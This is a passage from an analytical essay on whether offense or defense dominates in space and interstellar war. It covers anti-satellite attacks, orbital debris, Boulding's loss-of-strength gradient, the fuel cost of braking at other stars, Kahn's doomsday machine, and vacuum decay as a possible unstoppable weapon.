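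The article also compares high orbits to high ground. The comparison is partly right, since a missile can reach low orbit in minutes, but a weapon takes about five hours to climb from there to the geostationary belt, 36,000 kilometers up, by the route that uses the least fuel. However, height only gives the defender more warning, and the defender still needs a way to act on that warning.

Townsend doubts that space favors the attacker, although he accepts that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend. He argues that "the individual satellite doesn't matter", because armies need the information that satellites collect and carry. If an attacker disables one, its users can switch to another, perhaps a commercial one that also serves neutral countries. In a later article, *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020), he judged that the offense has a strong advantage against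 a single satellite, but that neither side has a general advantage in a fight over a constellation, a group of satellites that work together. He gave the defense a slight advantage in preserving a country's overall use of space.

| Writer | What counts as winning | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Disabling a satellite or stopping its mission | Offense |
| Kleitz | Taking and keeping the initiative | Offense |
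| The Space Review | Surviving the first blow and counterattacking well | Defense, if it has prepared |
| Townsend | Keeping a country's information flowing | Defense, slightly |

Much of the dispute is therefore about aims, since Goodman and Townsend agree that satellites are fragile. Townsend's measure is the better one for a country that can switch between many satellites, but it works less well for specialized satellites. He says no commercial system can replace missile-warning satellites, whose best protection is the enemy's fear of provoking a nuclear response.

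### Constellations, replacements and maneuver

A large constellation forces the attacker to destroy many targets, but this protects the network only if weapons don't become cheap. Suppose a network of 10,000 satellites can function with 6,000, and each satellite costs $2 million to build and launch. At $40 million per missile, destroying 4,000 satellites costs $160 billion even if every missile hits, while replacing them costs $8 billion. If mass production cuts the price of a missile to $1 million, the attack costs $4 billion, half the cost of replacing the satellites.

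Debris weakens this defense further. If each destroyed satellite broke into 500 trackable pieces, the attack would add 2 million pieces, about 50 times as many as trackers follow today. The pieces would start near the surviving satellites and could hit them, so the attacker might not have to shoot all 4,000. The defender might also have to wait years for drag to clear the orbit before sending replacements.

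Launching replacement satellites has become much cheaper. Goodman reports that the price of a heavy launch to low orbit in the United States fell from $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018. He cautions that the same rockets can deploy weapons quickly, so a rival may see them as a threat. That concern applies to weapons placed in orbit, but a missile fired from the ground doesn't need to reach orbital speed. Cheaper launches therefore help a defender who replaces satellites more than an attacker who fires at them from the ground.

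Maneuvering works well against debris that operators can track, but badly against missiles. A day after a satellite changes its speed along its path by 1 centimeter per second, it is about 2.6 kilometers from where it would otherwise have been, which is useful for avoiding debris. Against a missile, an ion engine that accelerates a satellite at 0.0002 meters per second squared moves it only about 36 meters in ten minutes, and a guided missile can easily correct for that.

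Other attacks could disable many satellites without hitting them one by one. The Mitchell Institute (2025) warns that China and Russia are developing weapons against ground stations and communication links as well as satellites. Cutting operators off from their satellites might also prevent the operators from steering them away from collisions, although Starlink's satellites can make some avoidance decisions automatically.

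A nuclear explosion in space is harder to guard against because it fills nearby orbits with radiation that damages electronics. In *Resilience from Above*, Garretson (2026) suggests clearing the radiation, keeping hardened spares in orbit, launching replacements quickly, and using aircraft or ground systems in the meantime. He expects these measures to give only partial protection in the near term.

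### Whether debris helps the attacker

One missile can create thousands of pieces of debris, which act as projectiles that nobody has to launch or aim. But nobody can control where the debris goes, so it also threaten​s the attacker's own satellites and those of neutral countries. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from low orbit and its rival gains 10. If debris ruins the orbit, the first country loses ten times as much as its rival, so the rival may accept its own loss if it mainly wants to hurt the first country. If both gain 100, they lose the same amount, and the attacker benefits only if it cares much less about its own loss than about its rival's.

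Under parity, the harm from debris is therefore mostly mutual. Debris can deter attacks as retaliation does, without anyone having to decide to retaliate. An attacker that still wants to use space has good reason to choose jamming, lasers or cyberattacks, which need not leave debris. These methods also make attacking less dangerous for the attacker.

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers the use of debris to keep a rival from reaching space at all. This would take far more debris than making low orbit unusable, because a rocket that crosses the dangerous altitudes in five minutes has only about 1/500,000 of the exposure of a satellite that stays there for five years. A rival could lose most of its satellites in low orbit and still send spacecraft through to higher orbits.

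### What would remain at maturity

At technological maturity, gravity would still fix orbital speeds, so satellites would follow predictable paths whenever their engines were off. Reaching a satellite's altitude would take much less energy than entering orbit there, and the atmosphere would clear debris from low altitudes faster than from high ones. Rivals on the same planet would have only minutes of warning before an attack.

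Other disadvantages of today's satellites would disappear. Townsend notes that military satellites can take nearly ten years to design and then operate for 10 to 15 more, so attackers usually have newer technology. At maturity, attackers would no longer have newer technology. Satellites could also refuel, and factories in orbit could replace them without launching anything from the ground.

A mature civilization could probably remove debris too. Slowing a fragment at 800 kilometers by about 160 meters per second makes it dip to 200 kilometers, where drag soon brings it down. If the 1.2 million pieces average 10 grams and a laser boils vapor off them at 10 kilometers per second, they need to absorb only about 10^10 joules in total. Even if only a thousandth of the light hit them, the laser would need to emit only about as much energy as a 1-gigawatt power station produces in three hours. The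 laser could also attack satellites, so a rival might not let anyone build it.

Physics sets the density at which a cascade starts, but *The Economics of Orbit Use* (2022) stresses that whether orbits reach that density depends on how many satellites owners choose to launch. Each owner gets the full benefit of its satellite but bears only part of the added risk. Better technology would not remove the incentive to launch, although a government or treaty could limit launches.

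Low orbit is also a poor model for a war between civilizations in different star systems. Each would probably control its own planets, so its enemy could not fire at its satellites from the ground.

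## How distance and terrain weaken an attacker

An attacker that doesn't share a planet with its target has to bring its forces from far away. Armies on Earth have a similar problem, which the economist Kenneth Boulding modeled in his 1962 book *Conflict and Defense*. His "loss-of-strength gradient" is the rate at which military power falls with distance from home. *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes his summary, "the further, the weaker". In his model, the boundary between two rivals lies where their strengths are equal.

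### Where two gradients meet

Suppose countries A and B are 1,000 kilometers apart. Each has 100 units of strength at home and 10 fewer for every 100 kilometers away. At x kilometers from A, A's strength is 100 − 0.1x and B's is 100 − 0.1(1,000 − x), so the two are equal at 500 kilometers.

In general, if countries A and B have home strengths H_A and H_B, lose g_A and g_B of that strength per kilometer, and are L kilometers apart, the boundary lies x = (H_A − H_B + g_B L)/(g_A + g_B) kilometers from A. The table shows what happens when one or both countries improve.

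| Case | Boundary's distance from A | Home strength A needs to equal B's 100 units at B's home |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose 10 units per 100 km | 500 km | 200 |
| Only A cuts its loss to 5 | 667 km | 150 |
| Both cut their loss to 5 | 500 km | 150 |
| A raises its home strength to 150 | 750 km | 200 |

A flatter gradient moves the boundary toward B only if B doesn't also improve. When both improve, invasion still becomes easier, because A needs 150 units instead of 200 to match B at home. If equal strength is enough to win, the ratio of attacker's to defender's strength needed for victory falls from 2 to 1.5. That ratio stays above 1 as long as distance weakens the attacker, so under parity each side is stronger at home.

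A can also move the boundary with a forward base. If it keeps 80 units at a base 400 kilometers from home, and their strength falls at the original rate from there, the boundary moves from 500 to 600 kilometers. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) reports that Boulding thought placing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way for the United States to improve its position against the Soviet Union than increasing its total power.

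The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the model leaves out uncertainty, so it can't explain Germany's gamble on a quick victory over France in 1914 (Schelling (1963), in *War Without Pain, and Other Models*). He also recalled Clausewitz's warning that an army that advances too far may be driven back instead of settling at a stable frontier. Boulding himself later had doubts, and by 1989 he considered it "virtually impossible" to measure a country's power as a single variable.

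### Why strength falls with distance

Supplies alone can produce a straight-line gradient. Suppose a wagon carries 1,000 kilograms of food and travels 20 kilometers a day, and its driver and animals eat 25 kilograms a day. They also need food for the way back, so each day of travel away from home reduces the delivery by 50 kilograms. The wagon delivers half its load at 200 kilometers and nothing at 400. An army can avoid this limit by taking food from the land it crosses, unless the defender destroys the food first.

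An attacker also needs more ships when each trip takes longer. If a ship takes 20 days to reach a war and 20 to return, an army that needs one shipload a day needs about 40 ships. At twice the distance it needs about 80, even if every ship arrives safely. Long routes also need guards. An army of 100 units that leaves five behind for every 100 kilometers has 50 left to fight at 1,000 kilometers.

Terrain can matter more than distance. Even at their strongest, Britain and the United States never tried to conquer the great powers of Europe and Asia. This is a puzzle for the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argues that great powers seek as much power as they can get. He explains it by the "stopping power of water", meaning that it is very hard to send an army across an ocean against a strong defender.

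Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that attacking across water costs more than attacking over land. The money that buys rifles for two soldiers who travel by land may buy only one rifle and a boat for a marine. But he also argues that water's stopping power depends on technology. Aircraft carriers make it easier to attack across an ocean, and anti-ship missiles make it harder again, so the balance depends on both technology and geography.

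Blagden supports this with attacks that planners had to postpone. In 1940 Germany defeated the British army in France but couldn't follow it across the English Channel. The Allies first agreed to land in France in 1942, but didn't land until 1944, after assembling a much larger force. Germany also delayed its 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union from mid-May to late June, largely because spring rain had left the ground too wet for tanks. The last case is especially useful because the two countries' resources hardly changed in those weeks. Blagden acknowledges that his cases leave out wars that geography prevented altogether.

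Blagden treats geography as important, but he also counts skill in using equipment as part of technology. His account therefore doesn't show that physical law alone decides the balance.

### Whether modern transport abolished the gradient

Boulding later thought that distance was losing its military importance, and some American politicians have used this idea to argue for bringing troops home from foreign bases. Aircraft can reach distant targets quickly, but they haven't replaced slower transport. In the Gulf War of 1990–1991, ships carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo that the United States sent to the region.

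A better argument for the gradient is that a rival can buy fast transport too, so the side closer to the fighting keeps an advantage. A rich country may outspend a closer opponent for a while, but it can't count on always being richer. This argument is even stronger at technological maturity, when both sides have the best transport that physics allows.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter raised a different objection, that miles are a poor measure of military distance. He wrote in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (Wohlstetter, 1968) that the main bottlenecks are usually local ports, roads and railroads near the fighting. He reported that the United States could deliver four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. Moving the Korean War 2,000 miles farther from the United States would have raised the annual cost of supporting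 American forces there by less than 0.3 percent of the war's total cost.

Mountains show the same pattern. The United States could deliver 200,000 tons a day to Calcutta, but armies in the Himalayas would receive supplies measured in mere tons a day. Wohlstetter's figures are good evidence against a smooth decline in strength with distance. However, they measure only transport capacity, and an enemy that could sink the ships would make the long ocean route much more expensive.

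Boulding's model can account for most of this if distance is measured by the cost of transport rather than in miles, a substitution Schelling mentions. An ocean route may then count as short and a mountain pass as long. The distance can also differ by direction, since an army on high ground can reach its attackers more easily than they can reach it.

Statistics also support a link between distance and war. Pickering compared ten measures of distance with records from 1946 to 2001, which contain 553,274 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 294 of them at war. He concludes that distance remains important and that each measure can be significant. The choice of measure still matters, because Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 kilometers apart even though their countries share a border. Neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so the link doesn't prove that distance weakens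 armies.

An experiment avoids that problem by setting the costs of conflict directly. In *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, a working paper that extends Boulding's model, participants were more likely to form exclusive territories when entering a conflict had a higher fixed cost. Interstellar expeditions would have a very high fixed cost, but the experiment can't show whether the gains from conquest would exceed it.

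### What it costs to stop at another star

A ship in space can coast any distance without fuel, so it uses fuel mainly to speed up and slow down. The rocket equation gives a mass ratio of e^(Δv/v_e) for speeding up by Δv with exhaust at speed v_e.

To stop at the target, the ship has to make the same change in speed again. It must carry the braking propellant through the first burn, so the two mass ratios multiply:

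e^(Δv/v_e) × e^(Δv/v_e) = e^(2Δv/v_e)

Braking therefore squares the mass ratio.

| Cruising speed divided by exhaust speed | Starting mass per kilogram that flies past | Starting mass per kilogram that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 kg | 7.4 kg |
| 2 | 7.4 kg | 55 kg |
| 3 | 20 kg | 400 kg |

Distance affects these figures only through the speed the attacker chooses. If a ship travels a distance d in time T, and spends little of that time speeding up or slowing down, its cruising speed is d/T and the mass ratio for stopping is e^(2d/(v_e T)). If the exhaust speed v_e is 3 percent of light speed and the attacker wants to arrive in 333 years, stopping at a star 10 light-years away takes 7.4 kilograms of starting mass per kilogram delivered. The requirement rises to 55 kilograms at 20 light-years and about 3,000 at 40 light-years.

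An attacker can avoid this increase by taking 1,333 years for the 40-light-year trip, which brings the ratio back to 7.4. Greater distance therefore requires either more mass or more time, and a slow fleet gives the defender longer to notice it and build more defenses.

If lasers at home push the ship up to speed, as Millidge suggests, the starting mass in the second row of the table falls from 55 kilograms to 7.4, though the attacker still has to power the lasers.

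### Braking with a magnetic sail

A magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire, could replace much of the braking propellant. Its magnetic field pushes against charged particles in the gas between the stars, which slows the ship much as air slows a parachute.

If the field sweeps up gas of density ρ over an area A and brings it to the ship's speed v, the drag on the ship is about ρAv². A ship of mass m then slows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every m/(ρA) meters.

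For a 1,000-tonne ship in gas with 100,000 charged particles per cubic meter, a field about 900 kilometers wide would make that distance one light-year. The ship would slow from 10 percent of light speed to 1 percent over 2.3 light-years and 90 years. This estimate treats the field's width as constant, although the width would change with speed.

With exhaust at 3 percent of light speed, a rocket that reaches 10 percent of light speed and then stops needs about 790 kilograms of starting mass per kilogram delivered. If a sail removes the first nine-tenths of the speed during braking, the rocket needs only about 39 kilograms, plus the extra mass needed to carry the sail. The squared mass ratio is therefore not an absolute barrier to invasion.

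However, the sail makes the ship easier to find. At 10 percent of light speed, the sail would transfer energy to the gas at nearly 3 trillion watts. Even if only a thousandth of that became radiation, the radiation would total almost 3 gigawatts, about three times the heat output of the habitat in the earlier detection example. The ship would also spend decades slowing down along a fairly predictable path.

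Projectiles don't need to brake, so the gas only heats and erodes them. This is an example of Blagden's point about geography, since the same region can help one kind of attacker and hinder another.

### Conquest and destruction

Apart from small losses to gas and dust, a projectile carries the same energy after 100 light-years as after one. An attacker trying to destroy a target therefore faces almost no loss-of-strength gradient in energy, though its information about the target still gets older with distance.

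Conquest, by contrast, requires an attacker to sustain its force after it arrives. Suppose an invasion force 10 light-years from home runs short of weapons. A request for more takes 10 years to reach home, and supplies sent at a tenth of light speed take another 100 years to arrive. The defender's factories may be only days or months away.

An invader could escape this problem by sending self-replicating machines like those described earlier, which would get their materials from local asteroids. The invader would then have to brake only a small factory instead of a whole army. This is the best answer to the argument that distance prevents conquest, but it works only if the defender fails to destroy the factory while it is still small.

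Even a successful conqueror takes on new weaknesses. Schelling notes that Viking raiders were hard to fight when their base was the open sea, but that those who settled in England had towns and fields to protect. A force that occupies a star system to use its resources likewise becomes a target for retaliation.

### Help from allies

Distance can also keep a defender's allies from arriving in time. Suppose an attacker 10 light-years away launches weapons that travel at half the speed of light and arrive after 20 years. An ally 10 light-years beyond the defender sees the launch after 20 years. Help sent at the same speed takes another 20 years, so it arrives 20 years too late.

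An ally only 2 light-years beyond the defender sees the launch after 12 years and can deliver help after 16, four years before the attack arrives. But if the weapons travel at 90 percent of light speed, they hit after about 11 years, before the ally sees the launch. Nearby allies are therefore much more useful against slow invasions than against fast projectiles, unless they have stationed forces with the defender in advance.

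In a longer war, late help can still be decisive. Schelling doubted that a two-country model could explain how the Americans won their independence, and France sent them ships and troops across the same ocean Britain had to cross. In a war between stars, friendly ships would have a further advantage over an invader's, because the defender could use its own lasers to slow the friendly ships as they arrived.

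## Whether known physics permits weapons that no defense can stop

The defenses described so far rely on deflecting a weapon, dodging it, hiding from it or replacing what it destroys. A few proposed weapons would defeat all of these defenses. Strategists began to debate such weapons in the early nuclear age, when they asked whether one country could build a device that would kill everyone.

### The doomsday machine

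Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an imaginary "Doomsday Machine" in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* (excerpted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014). In Kahn's example, the United States spends about $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life, protects it deep underground and connects it to a computer. If sensors detect, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer sets the device off. A Soviet leader who believed this would have no reason to attack.

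According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. A doomsday machine does very well on the first four. Kahn accepted that a coding error could set it off, but his main objection was the lack of control. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill everyone and nobody could intervene. Giving leaders a switch would not have satisfied him either, because he thought no country would pay to give a few people that much power over the world.

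Kahn also considered using the machine to forbid lesser acts. A country would publish a list of everything its rival must not do, and the machine would end the world if its computer detected a violation. But the rival could publish its own list, and each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine. In a magazine article from the same period, he argued that a threat to destroy the world over anything less than a direct attack would not be believable, even if the country meant it.

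Kahn objected to such a device, but Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague, recalls in an excerpt published by WTTW that Kahn thought one could be ready within ten years and would be relatively cheap. Kahn expected neither superpower to build one because both had too much to lose.

The physicist Leo Szilard had raised a similar possibility in a February 1950 radio discussion, printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950). He suggested that a country could design hydrogen bombs to spread long-lived radioactivity around the world, an idea that became known as the cobalt bomb. A country about to lose a war could then threaten to kill everyone, which would make it "invincible". When another speaker asked whether any country would really carry out this threat, Szilard said he didn't know, but he doubted that its enemy would take the risk. He added that moving people out of cities, the main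 protection against ordinary hydrogen bombs, would not help.

Another physicist, James Arnold, disagreed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950), he estimated that some areas would stay relatively uncontaminated and some people would survive. If he was right, the weapon would still be a terrifying threat, but it would not kill everyone.

### What physics allows

Known physics allows very large nuclear explosives, but the fallout from even a 10,000-megaton bomb would stay on one planet. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb of that size in the 1950s. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

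Physics also allows an attacker to redirect an asteroid. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that misuse of deflection technology might be more dangerous than natural impacts. This risk is a good reason to control the technology, but the defender can use it too. A civilization on several planets would also survive a single impact.

Self-replicating machines are possible too, since bacteria already copy themselves. Energy and waste heat limit how fast such machines could replicate. In a study published in 2000, Robert Freitas estimated that microscopic machines that consume living things would need about 20 months to consume all life on Earth if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius. Faster machines would run hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

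Freitas assumed that converting each kilogram of living matter takes about 100 million joules. The dry mass of life on Earth is about 10^15 kilograms, so converting all of it would release about 10^23 joules. If the machines finished in one day, they would give off heat about ten times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight.

Machines that take whole planets apart face the same limits. The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply the energy needed to pull the planet apart. More power from elsewhere would help only until the machines overheated. If they wasted one joule as heat for each joule of useful work and could tolerate 1,000 kelvin, the Earth's surface would need about 220,000 years to radiate the waste heat. Asteroids have much weaker gravity, so machines could take them apart far more quickly. A swarm could still do enormous damage, but its heat would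 help a defender find it.

Strangelets are more speculative. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some physicists have proposed that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, is more stable, and that a small lump of it, a strangelet, could convert any nucleus it touched into strange matter. Most calculations give small strangelets a positive electric charge, so they would repel nuclei instead of absorbing them.

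In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, includes strange matter among the dangers to a whole galaxy and puts the chance that it is a real threat at 20 percent. He supposes that an Earth converted to strange matter would scatter strangelets into space, but he doesn't explain how they would escape the planet's gravity. Unless something ejected them, distance would protect other planets, because strangelets convert only matter they touch.

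| Weapon | Status in physics | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large nuclear explosives | Allowed | Blast and fallout stay on one planet |
| Redirected asteroids | Allowed | A defender can push them too |
| Self-replicating machines | Allowed | Energy, waste heat and early destruction |
| Strangelets | Speculative | Contact, and probably electric repulsion |
| Vacuum decay | Speculative | Only the speed of light, once it starts |

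### How empty space could decay

In quantum field theory, fields fill all of space, and a vacuum is a state in which they have less energy than in any similar state. Our vacuum may be metastable, or a false vacuum, which means that a state with even less energy lies beyond an energy barrier, like a deeper valley beyond a mountain ridge. If the fields in a small region got past this barrier, they would form a bubble of lower-energy vacuum.

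The bubble's wall takes energy to make, while its interior releases energy. Let σ be the energy of each unit of wall area and ε the energy released by each unit of volume. In a simple model, a bubble of radius R has a total energy of

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

The wall's energy matters more in a small bubble, so the bubble shrinks. The total energy peaks when R is 2σ/ε. A bubble larger than this loses energy by growing, so it keeps growing, and its wall soon moves at almost the speed of light.

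Inside a vacuum decay bubble, particles would have different masses and atoms could not exist. Armor would fail because it is made of atoms, and dodging would fail because the bubble spreads in every direction. As Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out, other disasters leave gas and dust that might form new planets. Vacuum decay would leave neither.

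A bubble is extremely unlikely to form by chance, so vacuum decay matters here only if someone could cause it. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports an estimate of one decay every 10^794 years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years wide. The observable universe contains roughly 12,000 such cubes, so the expected wait for a decay anywhere in it is still about 10^790 years.

### What cosmic rays have already tested

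Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had already produced more violent collisions. When a particle of energy E hits a stationary particle of mass m, the energy available in the collision is about √(2Emc²). The most energetic cosmic ray on record had about 3 × 10^11 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). If it hit a proton at rest, about 800,000 GeV would be available, more than 50 times as much as in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. Many such collisions have happened during the Earth's history without destroying the vacuum.

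Cosmic rays are strong evidence that ordinary particle collisions are safe, but they don't rule out a deliberate method. *Destroying the universe* explains that cosmic rays test collisions between two particles. Collisions among three are very rare at the highest energies, and collisions among many at once have never happened naturally, but an advanced civilization might arrange one.

The essay considers the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass and may have a lower-energy state. It calculates that creating the smallest bubble of that state that would keep growing takes less than a kilojoule, about the energy needed to heat a spoonful of water by 15 degrees Celsius. The difficulty would be precision, because an enormous number of Higgs particles would have to converge in a single, perfectly coordinated wave. Random collisions would produce heat and debris instead, and nobody knows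 how to make the wave. This need for precision runs opposite to the usual argument for the attacker, that destroying something takes less precision than protecting it.

Tiny black holes might also trigger vacuum decay, though theorists disagree. Making one could require collisions at the Planck energy, where gravity becomes important even for single particles. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that a collider the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system, might reach that energy. Even then, the particles would be such small targets that they would almost never collide.

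### Possible is not the same as inducible

The most direct evidence of expert opinion is a survey reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025). Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 105 researchers how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. They received 20 replies.

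The average answer on metastability was 45.6 percent. Seven people answered between 70 and 95 percent, mostly because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts a metastable vacuum. Seven answered 10 percent or less, and many of them doubted that the theory holds at very high energies. The other six answered 50 percent, often to say that nobody can know.

Eleven of the 20 respondents gave a zero probability that technology could trigger decay. Some of them reasoned that if it could, the hot early universe or some later natural event would have triggered decay already. Five respondents gave a probability of 90 percent or more, reasoning that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics allows.

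Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent for this question, but that doesn't fit their breakdown of the answers. Five people answered at least 90 percent, one answered 50 and one answered 10, so the average across all 20 people must be at least 25.5 percent, even if everyone else answered zero. Multiplying the reported average by the 45.6 percent chance of metastability gives an overall chance of about 9 percent, while the corrected minimum gives about 12 percent. Both figures are rough, since the same people may have given high answers to both questions. The sample is also small, and some physicists declined because they feared the media would use the results to attack current experiments.

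*Destroying the universe* reaches its higher estimate of 25 percent by adding up separate possibilities:

- **The Higgs field:** The essay gives a 70 percent chance that the field is metastable. If it is, a civilization has a 10 percent chance of being able to make the coordinated wave and a 6 percent chance of succeeding with tiny black holes. Together these give about 11 percent.
- **Quantum gravity:** A future theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics may allow other lower-energy states. The essay gives this an 80 percent chance, and a civilization a 20 percent chance of exploiting it, for a total of 16 percent.

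These numbers are informed guesses, and the last 20 percent has the least support because nobody has a complete theory of quantum gravity. Still, both the essay and the survey treat triggering decay as much less likely than metastability.

Stone's essay on interstellar travel does not distinguish between whether vacuum decay is possible and whether anyone could cause it. It gives vacuum decay a 50 percent chance of being real, citing the survey. The commenter Lukas objected that this figure covers only whether decay is possible in principle. Stone replied that he was convinced by one respondent's argument that advanced enough technology can do anything physics permits. Lukas offered the counterexample of a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. This is a good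 reply because physics can allow a state without allowing any way to reach it.

### Many actors, one trigger

Stone argues that a galaxy-ending event becomes nearly inevitable once humanity settles many star systems. Spreading out protects against local disasters, but each independent system is also another chance for someone to start a disaster that reaches everyone. If N systems each have a chance p of doing so every century, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

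1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If 100 million systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century, the combined chance is about 10 percent in the first century, 63 percent within 1,000 years and more than 99.9 percent within 10,000. Torres and Deudney also worry about what scattered colonies might do to each other, but Stone's argument doesn't require any colony to fear or hate another, because an accident would be enough.

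The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the weapon is possible. If there is a 25 percent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at all, the chance that someone eventually triggers it cannot exceed 25 percent, however many systems there are. Stone's case is broader, because he lists other dangers and expects that many remain undiscovered.

He also assumes that the chance per century doesn't keep falling. If it halved every century in the same example, the total chance would never exceed about 18 percent. Systems that used the same AI or shared the same values would not be independent, so adding more of them would not multiply the danger in this way.

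In a 2026 sequel, Stone called the idea the "vulnerable universe" hypothesis, a name he took from the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that the danger requires actors who are powerful, numerous and free to develop different aims, and that removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce it. For example, a galactic government could limit how much energy each civilization controls, or settlers could give every star system similar AI. But the government could become tyrannical, and the shared AI could spread the same mistake everywhere. Stone says his probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from 20 to 70 percent "depending on the day".

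The sequel also changes his position on ordinary war. In 2025 he wrote that offense would always win once technology and resources reached their limits. By 2026 he thought basic physics probably favored the defender, though he was unsure by how much. His case now depends much more on weapons like vacuum decay than on lasers or projectiles.

### Whether anyone could prevent or escape it

One commenter on the 2025 essay expected a superintelligent AI to govern space before humanity settled other stars, so that nobody could start a dangerous project unobserved. Stone replied that the first interstellar mission might leave before such an AI existed. He conceded that later, faster ships could probably catch up with the mission, though the settlers might refuse to be governed. Monitoring is a plausible safeguard for humanity's own colonies, particularly if the trigger requires an accelerator the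 size of a planetary system, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a distant alien civilization.

Self-replicating machines are easier to counter. Stone says he cannot imagine a defense against a probe that studies its target and redesigns itself. Lukas thinks an advanced civilization could find and destroy the machines before they built dangerous weapons. Lukas also says Stone's main example concerns attacks on civilizations that have only just developed technology. The energy figures given earlier support Lukas, unless the machines can multiply in a region that nobody watches.

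The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements out of each other's reach, but only after about 20 billion years, according to a commenter in a discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. The commenter got that figure from a chatbot, though someone else in the discussion thought it seemed accurate. The commenter was correcting another participant's suggestion that probes leaving in opposite directions would separate faster than light and so be safe from each other's disasters. Two such probes, each travelling at 70 percent of light speed, have a relative speed of (0.7 + 0.7)/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 94 percent of light speed, so a signal from one can still reach the other.

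Until then, people could escape vacuum decay only if they were already traveling away from it at nearly the speed of light. If a fleet leaves t years before a bubble forms at its starting point and travels at a fraction β of light speed, it stays ahead for tβ/(1 − β) years, ignoring the expansion of space. At 99 percent of light speed, a head start of 1,000 years keeps the fleet safe for 99,000 years. To stay ahead for 10 billion years with a head start of a million years, it would need to travel at 99.99 percent of light speed. The fleet could never stop for long, and the bubble would kill everyone who had settled behind it.

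### A weapon that also kills its user

If a civilization can trigger vacuum decay, its rival can't protect itself, no matter how many resources it devotes to defense. By the cost ratio used so far, offense is then completely dominant for an attacker who wants to exterminate or destroy, though the weapon is useless to one who wants to seize territory.

Greenblatt's 80 percent estimate for defense dominance leaves out vacuum decay. Greenblatt separately put the chance that something like vacuum decay is achievable at about 40 percent, so the 80 percent estimate is a poor guide to whether settlers would survive.

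Threatening to trigger vacuum decay could even help defenders. The losing country in Szilard's scenario became invincible because its enemy could not safely finish the war. If every civilization could trigger vacuum decay and all wanted to survive, conquest would be extremely dangerous for everyone, much as Jervis argued about nuclear weapons.

The threat would work less well for extortion. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources and its rival demands 10, threatening to destroy everything otherwise. If the civilization cares only about its resources, it should hand over the 10 units when it thinks the rival is more than 10 percent likely to carry out the threat. Kahn's objection applies here, since few rivals would kill themselves over 10 units. A machine that acted automatically would make the threat more believable, but it would also carry the risk of accidents and the loss of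 control that made Kahn reject such a machine. The victim could also make the same threat in return.

Someone who wanted the universe destroyed would not fear retaliation or want payment, so neither deterrence nor bargaining would work. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end terrible suffering across a galaxy. Defenders could only try to find the device and stop its builder before the device was ready. That would be much easier if the device had to be as large as a planetary system than if it could fit inside a laboratory.
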